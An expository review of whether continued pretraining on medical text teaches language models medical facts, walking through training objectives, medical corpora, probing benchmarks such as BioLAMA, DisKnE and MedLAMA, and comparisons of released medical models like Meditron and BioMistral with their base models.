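# Does continued pretraining on domain text teach a language model domain facts? Text similarity and training length compared

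## Continued pretraining and how a model's factual knowledge is tested

Continued pretraining, also called domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) or continual pretraining, is the further training of an existing language model on raw text, with the same word-prediction objective as before. The original model is called the base model, and the specialist text is called the domain corpus. Most studies on this subject come from medicine, where the domain corpus usually consists of research articles or hospital notes. Many people who train such models hope they will know more medical facts than the base model. This is a reasonable hope, but it may not be met because the objective rewards predicting words and has no separate term for facts.

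### The training objective

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could stand in a given position. In next-word prediction it has only the tokens to the left to go on. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens:

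L = −(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, a correct token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. After each batch of text, the training procedure slightly shifts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, in the direction that lowers L. The chapter *Large Language Models* in Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (draft of January 2026) explains that nobody has to label the data, because the text itself supplies the right answer at every position.

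Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. It is the inverse of the probability that the model gives to a whole text, adjusted for length: P(w₁, …, wₙ) raised to the power −1/n. The probability of the whole text is the product of the token probabilities, so perplexity equals e to the power L. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if 20 tokens were equally likely. Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparisons are fair only between models that split text the same way.

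Masked-word prediction works differently. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained a model at Google that uses the context on both sides of a missing word. Their procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces most of these (80%) with a blank, swaps 10% for a random token and leaves 10% as they were, and the model has to recover the originals. If M is the set of tokens picked, the loss is

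L = −(1/|M|) Σ log P(wᵢ | the altered text), summed over the tokens in M.

Only the tokens in M count towards this loss, which *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes as an inefficiency. This also matters for facts, because in one pass through a sentence that names a drug, a masked model has only about a one in seven chance of having to predict any particular token of the drug's name.

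Neither loss separates facts from phrasing. In a 25-token sentence where one token carries the medical fact, raising that token's probability from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the sentence's perplexity by about 8%. If that token stays at 0.1 and each of the other 24 becomes 10% more probable, perplexity falls by about 9%. A model can achieve the second improvement by picking up the style of journal abstracts, so lower perplexity on medical text is weak evidence that it has gained medical knowledge.

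### What changes when training continues

Continued pretraining works much like the original pretraining. It starts from the base model's weights, keeps the same objective, and trains on the new text as if it came at the end of the original data. This differs from fine-tuning in the narrower sense, where the model trains on labelled examples of a task, such as questions paired with answers. The loss has no term for preserving what the base model already learned, so the model may lose some facts while it gains others.

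The vocabulary usually stays the same as well, which is a drawback for medical text. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2021) lists common medical terms that BERT's vocabulary lacks. "Insulin" is a single token, but "naloxone", the drug that reverses opioid overdoses, is split into four pieces (na-lo-xon-e) and "acetyltransferase" into seven. A model that continues from BERT has to learn about naloxone through these fragments.

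### Two medical corpora

PubMed is a free database of biomedical literature. It holds citations and abstracts, according to the US government's catalogue entry *MEDLINE/PubMed Citations*. Full articles are stored elsewhere, for example in the archive PubMed Central (PMC). PubMed had more than 36 million citations, according to a 2023 National Library of Medicine leaflet. In *BioBERT*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) assembled training text of 4.5 billion words from PubMed abstracts and 13.5 billion words from PMC full articles. BERT's training text had 3.3 billion words.

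The standard collection of hospital notes is part of MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, report that the database covers 38,597 adults, admitted between 2001 and 2012, and 7,870 newborns. It contains about 2 million notes, including discharge summaries, nursing notes and radiology reports. Software replaced names and other identifiers with placeholders, which remain in the text (*Hurtful Words*, 2020), and moved the dates into the years 2100 to 2200. Users must take a course on research with human participants and sign a data use agreement, so general web collections are unlikely to include the data.

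Abstracts and clinical notes present facts very differently. An abstract might contain the sentence "Naloxone, an opioid antagonist, reverses the respiratory depression that opioids cause." A nursing note might read "Pt unresponsive, RR 6, Narcan 0.4 mg IV x1 w/ good effect." (Both examples are invented; RR is the respiratory rate and Narcan a brand name for naloxone.) The abstract states a general finding, while the note records one event in one patient, in abbreviations and without the word "opioid". A pharmacologist can infer the general fact from the note, but a model that trains on it gets only evidence that "Narcan" tends to appear near "unresponsive".

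Subject matter differs too. MIMIC-III reflects the patients admitted to intensive care. Johnson and colleagues report that circulatory diseases were the primary diagnosis in more than a third of adult stays, and drug poisoning in 705 of 49,083 stays.

### The early models

Four models recur in the literature, and their names say little about how they relate to one another.

| Model | Starting point | Training text | Vocabulary |
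|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | Random weights | English Wikipedia and BooksCorpus, a collection of books | From general text |
| BioBERT (2019) | BERT | PubMed abstracts, in some versions also PMC articles | BERT's |
| ClinicalBERT (2019) | BioBERT | MIMIC-III notes | BERT's |
| PubMedBERT (2021) | Random weights | PubMed | From PubMed |

ClinicalBERT is a small family of models. In *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) released models that continue from either BERT or BioBERT, each in a version trained on all notes and a version trained on discharge summaries only. The table shows the BioBERT line, which was therefore trained on general text, then research literature, then notes.

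Gu and colleagues trained PubMedBERT from scratch to challenge the practice of continued pretraining. They argued that a model that starts from general text keeps an unsuitable vocabulary and may never fully lose the influence of its starting weights. PubMedBERT is an imperfect comparison for BioBERT because the two models differ in both vocabulary and starting weights.

The models also differ in training length, which researchers often measure in steps, where one step is one update of the weights. The first version of BioBERT that used both PubMed and PMC took 470,000 steps and ClinicalBERT took 150,000, a ratio of about three. The difference is larger in tokens. A BioBERT step covered 98,304 tokens and a ClinicalBERT step at most 4,096, so BioBERT trained on roughly 46 billion tokens and ClinicalBERT on roughly 0.6 billion, a ratio of about 75. Training length can also be measured in epochs,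 or full passes over the training text. BERT's original training took about 40 epochs, while BioBERT's 200,000 steps on PubMed amount to about four at most.

Researchers still use this kind of continued pretraining. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) trained ModernBERT, a newer general model of BERT's type, on up to 50 billion more tokens, of which 60% were biomedical literature, 20% medical instruction data and 20% MIMIC-III notes. For most of the run, they replaced masked-word prediction with next-word prediction, the objective used to train well-known chatbots.

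### One fact, three tests

To test a model for a fact, researchers have to turn the fact into a sentence the model can complete or a question it can answer. For example, the fact that naloxone reverses opioid overdoses could become any of the following:

| Format | Item | Counts as correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze probe | The drug that reverses an opioid overdose is ____. | "Naloxone" ranks first among the candidate words |
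| Paraphrased question | Which medicine do doctors give to counteract an overdose of opioids? | The answer names naloxone |
| Multiple-choice item | Which of these drugs reverses an opioid overdose? (A) flumazenil (B) naloxone (C) atropine (D) acetylcysteine | The model picks B |

The cloze probe suits masked models best because they were trained to fill in blanks. Petroni and colleagues made it a standard method with LAMA, a test set from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They took triples of subject, relation and object, wrote a template sentence for each relation, and checked where the model ranked the correct word among all the words in a fixed list. Medical versions such as BioLAMA and MedLAMA followed.

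A wrong answer on such a probe does not prove that the model lacks the fact. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of these methods, collects studies in which rewording a prompt without changing its meaning changed the model's answer. For this reason, *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) treats a LAMA score as a lower bound on what the model has stored. Rephrasing the probe as a question may draw out the fact, but it can fail in the same way because it is only one more wording. Medical names cause a further problem because vocabularies split them differently. The cloze probe above needs four blanks with BERT's vocabulary but only one with PubMedBERT's, so the test is not quite the same for both models. A model would also score zero for answering "nalmefene", even though that answer is correct, since nalmefene is another drug that reverses opioid overdoses.

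*Inside-Out* (2025) provides more direct evidence that models store facts they do not produce. It compares two ways of ranking candidate answers, one based on the model's outputs and one on its internal activations. In three large language models, the internal ranking was more accurate, by an average relative gap of 40%.

A cloze test can also overstate what a model knows, because lucky or easy guesses count as correct, so its score is not strictly a lower bound. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, cites work in which BERT guessed answers from shallow cues in the wording. In a medical test, a model could complete "The anthrax vaccine protects against ____" by copying "anthrax" from the sentence.

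Guessing is a larger problem in multiple choice. If a model has learned a share k of the answers and picks at random among four options for the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, so an accuracy of 55% means it has learned 40%. This correction assumes random guessing, but a model can also rule out options. In the example above, a model that associates flumazenil with sedatives, atropine with nerve agents and acetylcysteine with paracetamol can reach naloxone by elimination. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve current models on medical questions with and without the answer choices and concluded that a substantial part of the multiple-choice score comes from using the choices. The strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from the four choices alone.

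The training text may also contain the test questions themselves, which researchers call contamination. Contamination inflates the score in any test format. A corpus that states the tested facts in ordinary prose is not contaminated, since continued pretraining relies on such statements.

None of these formats shows where a fact came from. If the domain model answers "naloxone", the base model may have given the same answer, and the only way to check is to give both models the same test. Even then, the difference between their scores is a net figure. A rise from 40 to 45 correct answers out of 100 could mean five facts gained, or fifteen gained and ten lost. The score could also rise without the model learning any new facts. After training on billions of words of medical prose, a model may respond better to medical phrasing and produce facts that the base model had stored but did not supply.

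### Three questions and two kinds of similarity

Comparing a model's test results before and after continued pretraining shows whether its recall of domain facts improves. Measuring how much the improvement depends on the new text stating the tested facts or resembling the test questions requires comparing different training corpora. The cleanest way to measure the effect of longer training is to test copies of one model saved at several points in the same run.

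Comparisons between released models tend to mix up the effects of the training text's content and its amount. If BioBERT and ClinicalBERT scored differently on a test of drug facts, the cause might be that one trained on articles and the other on notes, that they trained on very different numbers of tokens, or that one was the starting point for the other. Content and amount are hard to separate even within one corpus. A second epoch doubles the number of exposures (times the model trains on a passage stating a given fact) but does not change fact coverage (the share of tested facts that the corpus states). Training on the same number of tokens of fresh text adds just as much training but may also raise coverage.

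"Similar" text is ambiguous in this literature. It can mean domain text that resembles the facts or tasks the model will be tested on. This is looser than fact coverage, since the nursing note about Narcan resembles a question on overdoses without stating the answer. Text can also resemble the test closely overall but differ in the part being tested. Alsentzer and colleagues tested their models on finding names and other identifiers in hospital notes. The test notes contained realistic invented names, while the MIMIC-III notes used for training had placeholders in the same positions.

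The other meaning is similarity between the domain corpus and the base model's original training text. Researchers can measure either kind of similarity, for instance by comparing vocabularies, but a corpus can have one without the other. PubMed was similar to a test of medical facts but fairly different from the Wikipedia text and books that BERT originally trained on. For many recent base models, PubMed is similar to both the test and the original training text. The Pile, a widely used general training corpus, includes PubMed articles, and Touchent and de la Clergerie note that data mixtures like ModernBERT's commonly include biomedical corpora such as PubMed. Such a model may already have trained on the same abstracts that continued pretraining would add. MIMIC-III notes are probably still new to it, but they seldom contain explicit statements of the general facts that medical exams test.

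## Fill-in-the-blank and disease-knowledge tests of early biomedical models

The first large tests of medical facts in language models appeared around 2021 and used BERT and its successors. These models are now outdated, and the standard BERT has about 110 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in current chatbots. The tests are still useful, partly because they cover the full sequence from BERT to BioBERT to ClinicalBERT and partly because they revealed several ways a model can score well without knowing the facts.

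### BioLAMA

*Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) introduced BioLAMA, the medical counterpart of LAMA, built from 49,036 triples of subject, relation and object. Of these, 22,017 came from the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database (CTD), which records how chemicals, genes and diseases interact. Another 21,164 came from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large collection of medical vocabularies, and 5,855 came from the general database Wikidata. The triples cover 36 relations, such as the one between a disease and its symptoms or between a chemical and the proteins it activates. Sung and colleagues dropped every triple whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as "iron deficiency" and "iron", so that a model cannot succeed by copying.

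The score is top-k accuracy. Acc@1 is the share of questions for which the model's first answer is accepted, and Acc@5 is the share for which at least one of its first five is. Acc@5 suits medicine because most diseases have several symptoms and many have several treatments. Low scores were to be expected because the models had to compose their answers freely, and the answers averaged 4.5 tokens in BERT's vocabulary, whereas every answer in LAMA is a single token.

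Sung and colleagues used two kinds of prompt. With the help of domain experts they wrote manual prompts such as "[X] has symptoms such as [Y]", and for each relation kept the wording that worked best on a small development set. For the learned prompts they used OptiPrompt, a method from Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*. OptiPrompt replaces the words of the template with vectors (lists of numbers) and adjusts these by training, while the model's own weights stay fixed. For one relation with a set D of training facts, it minimises

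L = −(1/|D|) Σ log P(correct object | subject, prompt vectors).

The training facts were 40% of the triples, and half of the triples were kept for the test. The table gives Acc@5 in percent.

| Model | CTD, manual | UMLS, manual | Wikidata, manual | Average, manual | Average, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.20 | 1.99 | 6.04 | 3.08 | 6.25 |
| BioBERT | 3.25 | 3.82 | 11.20 | 6.09 | 11.98 |
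| Bio-LM | 7.30 | 8.88 | 25.92 | 14.03 | 18.51 |

BioBERT scored about twice as high as BERT with either kind of prompt, which is reasonable evidence that continued pretraining raised recall. The absolute gain was small, though. With manual prompts, BioBERT answered only three more questions in a hundred correctly. The average also weights the three databases equally, so Wikidata makes up a third of the score despite having only 12% of the triples.

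BioBERT's correct answers came mostly from a few relations. With manual prompts, its first answer was always wrong on at least ten of the 15 CTD relations. On Wikidata, it reached an Acc@5 of 29.01 for the symptoms of a disease but only 4.10 for the drugs that treat one. Bio-LM reached 37.85 and 39.75 on the same two relations. A likely reason for BioBERT's gap is that many symptoms are everyday words such as "fever" and "cough", while its vocabulary splits many drug names into pieces. A keyword search of PubMed averaged 11.56, well above BioBERT with manual prompts, so PubMed evidently contains many facts that BioBERT did not produce.

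### PubMed text and PubMed vocabulary

Bio-LM's lead over BioBERT is harder to interpret because the models differ in several ways, any of which may explain it. Lewis, Ott and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Language Models for Biomedical and Clinical Tasks*, based Bio-LM on the design of RoBERTa, a general BERT-type model trained on about ten times as much text as BERT. Because they gave Bio-LM a vocabulary drawn from PubMed, they trained it from random weights instead of continuing to pretrain an existing model. Training ran for 500,000 steps of up to 8,192 passages, each 512 tokens long. That is about 2 trillion tokens, over 40 times as many as the first version of BioBERT was trained on.

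Lewis and colleagues also released versions that keep RoBERTa's vocabulary and continue from RoBERTa's weights. Yao, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Extracting Biomedical Factual Knowledge Using Pretrained Language Model*, tested these on one relation, the symptoms of a disease. Acc@5 was 21.8% for RoBERTa, 24.3% after continued pretraining on PubMed and PMC, and 28.1% for Bio-LM, which has its own vocabulary and was trained from random weights. Acc@1 fell from 11.0% to 9.4% with continued pretraining. BioBERT improved much more over BERT on the same questions, with Acc@5 rising from 16.1% to 28.9%. RoBERTa may have had less to gain because it started out ahead of BERT.

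The PubMed vocabulary was no longer an advantage when the training text also included MIMIC-III notes. The version with RoBERTa's vocabulary scored 28.5%, and the version with the PubMed vocabulary scored 27.3%. Yao and colleagues give no error margins, and differences of this size on a single relation could be noise.

### Guessing from the template

On two of BioLAMA's three databases, the best language model did worse than a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. On CTD, the baseline is right 11.13% of the time on average, while the best model's Acc@1 was 4.82%. On UMLS, the baseline averages 9.67% and the best model scored 8.25%. The best model did better on Wikidata, where it scored 11.97% and the baseline averages 5.76%.

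The models' answers also tended to repeat. Given four different chemicals and asked which proteins they activate, Bio-LM put ESR1, an oestrogen receptor, first every time. Sung and colleagues measured this tendency with prompt bias, adapted from Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*. For each relation, they counted how often each answer came first across all the test subjects. They then hid the subject, as in "____ has symptoms such as ____", and recorded the probability the model gave to each of the same answers. Prompt bias is the correlation between the two lists. Here is an invented example with five answers:

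| Answer | Share of first answers, subject shown (x) | Probability, subject hidden (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 40% | 35% |
| Pain | 20% | 30% |
| Headache | 20% | 15% |
| Cough | 10% | 15% |
| Rash | 10% | 5% |

Both columns average 20%. Pearson's correlation coefficient is

r = Σ(x − 20)(y − 20) / √(Σ(x − 20)² · Σ(y − 20)²) = 500 / √(600 · 600) ≈ 0.83.

The language models in BioLAMA gave much the same mix of answers whether or not the question named the disease or drug it was about. The correlations between the two mixes were above 0.6, and BERT's was the highest.

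A model that knows the facts can also show a high correlation. If the shares in the example matched the true frequencies, with fever the right answer for 40% of the diseases, a model that answered every question correctly would produce exactly these shares. If its default guesses also followed the true frequencies, its prompt bias would be close to 1. Ruling this out requires a test in which no answer is common. Cao and colleagues built such a test from general facts, with every answer to a relation equally frequent. The five most common correct answers covered 7.78% of the questions, but the five most common predictions of BERT's larger version covered 52.18%. Its accuracy was 16.47%, compared with 30.36% on LAMA, so about half of the apparent knowledge depended on LAMA's uneven answers. The rest probably did not, since always giving the most common answer would have scored only 1.68%. Nobody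 has reported the same control for BioLAMA, although Sung and colleagues reduced the share of the most frequent answers when they built it.

*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) measures bias differently, using only the answers given with the subject hidden. It computes 1 − H/H_max, where H is the entropy of the answers' probabilities and H_max is the entropy if all answers were equally likely. For the invented example this gives 1 − 1.45/1.61 ≈ 0.10, a mild bias. The entropy measure shows how strongly the template favours some answers, whereas the correlation shows how closely the model's actual answers follow that preference. The answer "science" had an average probability of 8.30% across the templates for one relation, but 52.79% with the template "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements". *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) reports similar preferences in LAMA's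 own manual prompts.

Learned prompts have another problem, because the facts used to train them reveal which answers are common. Zhong and colleagues showed that a simple word-counting classifier, without a language model, could predict 24.6% of LAMA's facts from other facts about the same relations. For instance, it learned that organisations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA. OptiPrompt even drew some correct answers from a network with random weights. BioLAMA's results fit this pattern. Learned prompts raised Bio-LM's Acc@5 from 8.88 to 20.19 on UMLS, but slightly lowered it on Wikidata, where the most common answers cover fewer questions. The manual prompts may also have been clumsier for UMLS, so part of the improvement could be real. Either way, Bio-LM's score of 18.51 is a poor estimate of how many facts it had learned. BioBERT's advantage over BERT is more credible,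 because both models' prompts were trained on the same facts.

### DisKnE: matching patients to diseases

Alghanmi, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2021) introduced a test called DisKnE in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Disease Knowledge*. A model reads a short description of a patient and the name of a disease, and decides whether the description implies the disease. In one example, the patient has started on the cold remedies Mucinex and Robitussin, and the correct disease is "sinus disease". They took the pairs in which the description does imply the disease from two existing sets of medical sentence pairs, and sorted them by whether the clue was a symptom (112 pairs), treatment (60), test (116) or procedure (70). In another 259 pairs, the description already names the disease in other words, such as "urinary tract infection" when the disease is given as "UTI".

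They made the incorrect pairs from common, plausible diseases by replacing the original disease with each of the ten most similar ones that occurred elsewhere in the data. They measured similarity with cui2vec, a numerical representation of medical concepts learned from insurance claims, clinical notes and journal articles. They excluded broader and narrower terms because these could also be correct, as a patient with pneumonia also has a lung disorder.

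Unlike BioLAMA with manual prompts, DisKnE requires fine-tuning, since the model has to learn the yes-or-no task. To keep the model from learning facts about a disease from the training examples, Alghanmi and colleagues made a separate training set for each disease tested and removed every example that mentioned that disease, even under a synonym. They also cut the second sentence of each pair down to the name of the disease, because models could infer answers from its phrasing. On the treatment questions with the original sentences, ClinicalBERT scored 65 without the patient's description and 64 with it. With the shortened sentences, it scored 29 without the description and 60 with it.

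These scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases the model finds). With ten wrong diseases for each right one, a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 1/11 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 17 out of 100. The table shows averages weighted by the number of examples, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

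| Clue in the description | BERT | BioBERT | ClinicalBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 51 ± 2.7 | 47 ± 6.0 | 49 ± 3.1 |
| Treatments | 45 ± 2.4 | 54 ± 1.6 | 51 ± 5.3 |
| Tests | 31 ± 3.7 | 32 ± 1.2 | 31 ± 2.6 |
| Disease in other words | 72 ± 3.0 | 76 ± 1.4 | 74 ± 1.8 |

For procedures, the average with every disease counted equally was 46 for BERT, 44 for BioBERT and 49 for ClinicalBERT.

Plain BERT, trained only on general text, scored highest on symptoms and lowest on treatments. Alghanmi and colleagues attribute this to BERT's training on Wikipedia, whose disease articles describe symptoms at length, whereas scientific articles probably concentrate on treatments, procedures and tests. In support, they cite *Infusing Disease Knowledge into BERT for Health Question Answering*, in which He, Zhu and colleagues (2020) gave several models extra training based on the structure of Wikipedia's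 disease articles. This raised BioBERT's accuracy on consumer health questions from 68.29% to 72.09%.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. BioBERT is a continuation of BERT, so it had trained on Wikipedia too, and its later training on articles must have weakened something BERT had learned about symptoms for the explanation to work. BERT should also have trailed BioBERT on tests and procedures, but the two scored about the same. SciBERT provides better support, since it was trained from scratch on scientific papers and led on both (37 on tests, and 62 on procedures with diseases counted equally). Alghanmi and colleagues did not count how often each corpus mentions symptoms or treatments, so the link remains a conjecture. It is also hard to square with the finding by Yao and colleagues that BioBERT named symptoms much better than BERT. However, their task went from disease to symptom,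 while this one went from symptoms to disease, and a model may manage one without the other.

### Did each round of training help?

In DisKnE's main results, scores do not improve steadily from BERT to BioBERT to ClinicalBERT; they fall and then rise on symptoms, and rise and then fall on treatments. Most of these changes are too small to interpret. BioBERT scores four points below BERT on symptoms, which is less than BioBERT's standard deviation, and ClinicalBERT scores three points below BioBERT on treatments, which is less than ClinicalBERT's. However, BioBERT's nine-point gain over BERT on treatments is well outside the variation between runs.

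Even that rise rests on about 60 correct pairs spread over a handful of diseases. The standard deviations measure only how much the score varies when the same model is retrained on the same examples, not how much it would change with other patients or diseases. Scores for individual diseases varied widely. On treatments for "heart disease", BERT scored 89 and BioBERT 22, while for "hypertensive disorder" BERT scored 22 and BioBERT 67. Some diseases had only two correct pairs in a category.

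The results also depend on how the wrong diseases are chosen. When Alghanmi and colleagues picked them at random instead of by similarity, the biomedical models did better than BERT in every clue category except procedures, and ClinicalBERT scored highest on symptoms. The table compares some of these results with those of MedLAMA, another fill-in-the-blank test.

| Test | BERT | BioBERT | ClinicalBERT |
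|---|---|---|---|
| DisKnE treatments, similar wrong diseases (F1) | 45 | 54 | 51 |
| DisKnE treatments, random wrong diseases (F1) | 46 | 59 | 64 |
| DisKnE tests, random wrong diseases (F1) | 43 | 51 | 53 |
| DisKnE procedures, random wrong diseases (F1) | 67 | 58 | 65 |
| MedLAMA (Acc@10, %) | 7.0 | 15.5 | 8.6 |

When the wrong diseases are random, the scores on treatments and tests rise at each step of the chain. Continued pretraining may have taught the models which broad area of medicine a drug or test belongs to, which would be enough to tell pneumonia from a stroke but not from another chest infection.

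MedLAMA shows the clearest loss. The benchmark, introduced in *Rewire-then-Probe* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2021), has 1,000 questions for each of 19 relations from UMLS. BioBERT more than doubled BERT's score, but ClinicalBERT, which continues from BioBERT on hospital notes, lost about 80% of that gain. The standard deviations were all below one point. The loss does not show that longer training is harmful, since the kind of text changed along with the amount. Training on hospital notes alone may have overwritten some of what BioBERT had learned or made it harder to retrieve. BlueBERT, which continues from BERT on PubMed abstracts and MIMIC-III notes together, scored 19.9%, so a model trained partly on notes can still score well.

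### How far the results depend on the probe

The MedLAMA scores above come from a method that Meng and colleagues designed, and other methods gave much lower scores. When they ranked candidate answers by the probabilities BioBERT gave to each answer's tokens, its Acc@10 was 3.0%. Their own method first gives the model under a minute of extra training on 10,000 PubMed sentences, teaching it to represent the two halves of each sentence similarly. The model then answers a question by finding the medical term whose representation is closest to the question's. This raised BioBERT's Acc@10 to 15.5%. The method seems mostly to make existing knowledge easier to retrieve, since the sentences are too few to add many facts and Wikipedia sentences worked about as well.

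The same method did not always help. On BioLAMA, it cut BioBERT's average Acc@5 to 3.1%, about half of its score with manual prompts. Scores also depend on the answer key. A cell biologist judged 150 of PubMedBERT's answers on MedLAMA and found 33 fully correct, though only 13 matched the answers listed in UMLS.

Yao and colleagues tried to draw out more knowledge by placing part of a patient's hospital note before the blank. When the passage named the correct symptom and no other, BioBERT's Acc@5 rose from 28.9% to 51.7%, and BERT's from 16.1% to 22.6%. A model can achieve this by copying from the passage, so they also added passages with symptoms that did not belong to the disease and compared how the model ranked correct and wrong symptoms, counting ranks beyond 25 as 25. On average, BERT ranked correct symptoms 4.6 places higher than wrong ones, and BioBERT 6.7 places higher. The gap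 was 5.4 places for RoBERTa and 7.5 after continued pretraining on PubMed and PMC.

Adding MIMIC-III to that training text without changing the number of training steps reduced the gap to 6.6, even though the test passages were also hospital notes. Yao and colleagues suggest that the two sets of notes differed too much in content, since the test notes came from general care and MIMIC-III's came from emergencies. The gaps don't measure only knowledge, because common symptoms such as pain are both more often the correct answer and easier to predict.

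In *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) tested 16 BERT-era models on fill-in-the-blank templates and on naturally occurring sentences with parts blanked out. On a set of general facts available in both forms, average Acc@1 was 21% with natural sentences and 11% with templates. The models also repeated the same answers more often with templates.

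Shaier and colleagues made 88,666 fill-in-the-blank questions from PubMed abstracts newer than any of the biomedical models. Average Acc@1 was 18% for chemicals and 12% for genes, compared with 1.1% on BioLAMA's Wikidata questions and 0.2% on its CTD questions. The two tests cover different facts, so comparing these figures does not isolate the effect of BioLAMA's templates. Natural sentences also contain extra clues, and a model that has learned the style of abstracts can fill some blanks without having learned the underlying facts.

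The three models trained only on biomedical text scored highest on both kinds of question, with PubMedBERT first. BlueBERT beat BERT on the Wikidata templates (Acc@1 of 1.3% against 0.8%) but did worse on the natural sentences about chemicals (14% against 18%). Continued pretraining therefore appears to have raised BlueBERT's recall on one test and lowered it on the other.

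## Released medical models compared with the general models they came from

From 2023 on, many developers built medical models from general models far larger than BERT, such as Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral AI's Mistral, which anyone can download. These have 7 to 70 billion weights and predict the next word, so researchers can give the same exam question directly to a medical model and its base model.

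### What the developers reported

*MEDITRON-70B* (Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, 2023) describes two models that continue pretraining from Llama 2: Meditron-7B, with 7 billion weights, and Meditron-70B, with 70 billion. The domain corpus had 48 billion tokens. Most came from about 5 million full papers in PubMed and PMC, and the rest from 16 million abstracts, 46,000 clinical guidelines and some general text (1%), which the team added to limit forgetting.

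In *BioMistral*, Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024) started from Mistral 7B Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. They trained it on 3 billion tokens of PMC articles for 1.5 epochs, so BioMistral's training was about a tenth as long as Meditron's.

Both teams used the same four sources of questions, which recur in most later work.

| Test | What it asks | Test questions |
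|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Questions in the style of the US licensing exam, with four or five options | 1,273 |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams, four options | 4,183 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | Exams in subjects such as anatomy and genetics, four options | 100 to 310 per subject |
| PubMedQA | Yes, no or maybe, about an abstract supplied with the question | 500 |

Unlike the other tests, PubMedQA supplies the abstract with each question, so it measures reading more than recall. The next table therefore also includes an average without PubMedQA. All figures are multiple-choice accuracy in percent, and each prompt included three or five solved examples.

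| Model | All tests | PubMedQA | Without PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38.6 | 49.1 | 36.0 |
| Meditron-7B | 42.8 | 69.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 60.8 | 72.8 | 57.8 |
| Meditron-70B | 63.3 | 79.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 51.2 | 72.2 | 48.9 |
| BioMistral 7B | 50.3 | 37.6 | 51.7 |

PubMedQA distorts the averages in both directions. It accounts for nearly all of Meditron-7B's gain, and it puts BioMistral behind its base model on average even though BioMistral did better on eight of the ten tests. On the questions that require recall, which PubMedQA's do not, the gains were 0.2 points for Meditron-7B, 1.4 for Meditron-70B and 2.8 for BioMistral.

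The PubMedQA scores were also very unstable. Llama-2-7B's score had a spread of ±51 points across three random choices of solved examples. When Labrak and colleagues rounded BioMistral's weights to 4 bits to save memory, one rounding method raised its score from 37.6% to 61.7%, and another lowered it to 22.4%. Rounding cannot add medical knowledge, so BioMistral's low score before rounding probably reflects how it chose between "yes", "no" and "maybe".

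Meditron's developers also trained the 7B model on several data mixtures and then fine-tuned each version on exam questions. Adding abstracts and guidelines to the full papers raised PubMedQA from 63.2% to 74.4%. MedQA and MedMCQA rose by about one point each, and MMLU fell by two. The improvement was mostly on PubMedQA, which is made of abstracts. The larger mixture also had about a quarter more tokens, but extra training alone would not obviously improve one test so much more than the others.

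### Pairing each medical model with its base model

Neither team chose the prompt wording separately for the base model or tested whether the differences could be due to chance. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) did both for ten medical language models and their base models. It extended *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), which covered seven of the ten and found similar results.

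A model's score can change considerably depending on whether the prompt sets off the word "Question" with asterisks or hash marks, so Jeong and colleagues chose a prompt for each model separately. They combined eleven formats, ten sampled and one default, with ten sets of three solved examples. For each model they kept whichever of the 110 combinations scored best on a separate set of validation questions. In the zero-shot tests, which have no solved examples, they chose only among the formats. If a model's developers had recommended a complete format, as BioMistral's had, Jeong and colleagues used that one.

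They then compared the two models on the test questions with a bootstrap. This method draws questions at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test, then subtracts the general model's score on that sample from the medical model's. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the differences as a confidence interval. The medical model wins if the whole interval is above zero, loses if it is all below zero, and ties otherwise.

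The comparison of medical knowledge covered seven of the ten models, leaving out the three Med42 models because their developers had trained them on questions from the same exam collections. Running seven models on 13 tests, with two model-test pairs excluded for a similar reason, gave 89 comparisons.

| Prompt | Medical model wins | Tie | Medical model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
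| Three solved examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |

These results are much less favourable than the developers' own, and differences in evaluation method account for a good part of the gap. The medical models' zero-shot win rate rose from 9.0% to 74.2% when Jeong and colleagues chose prompts to suit only those models and counted any lead as a win.

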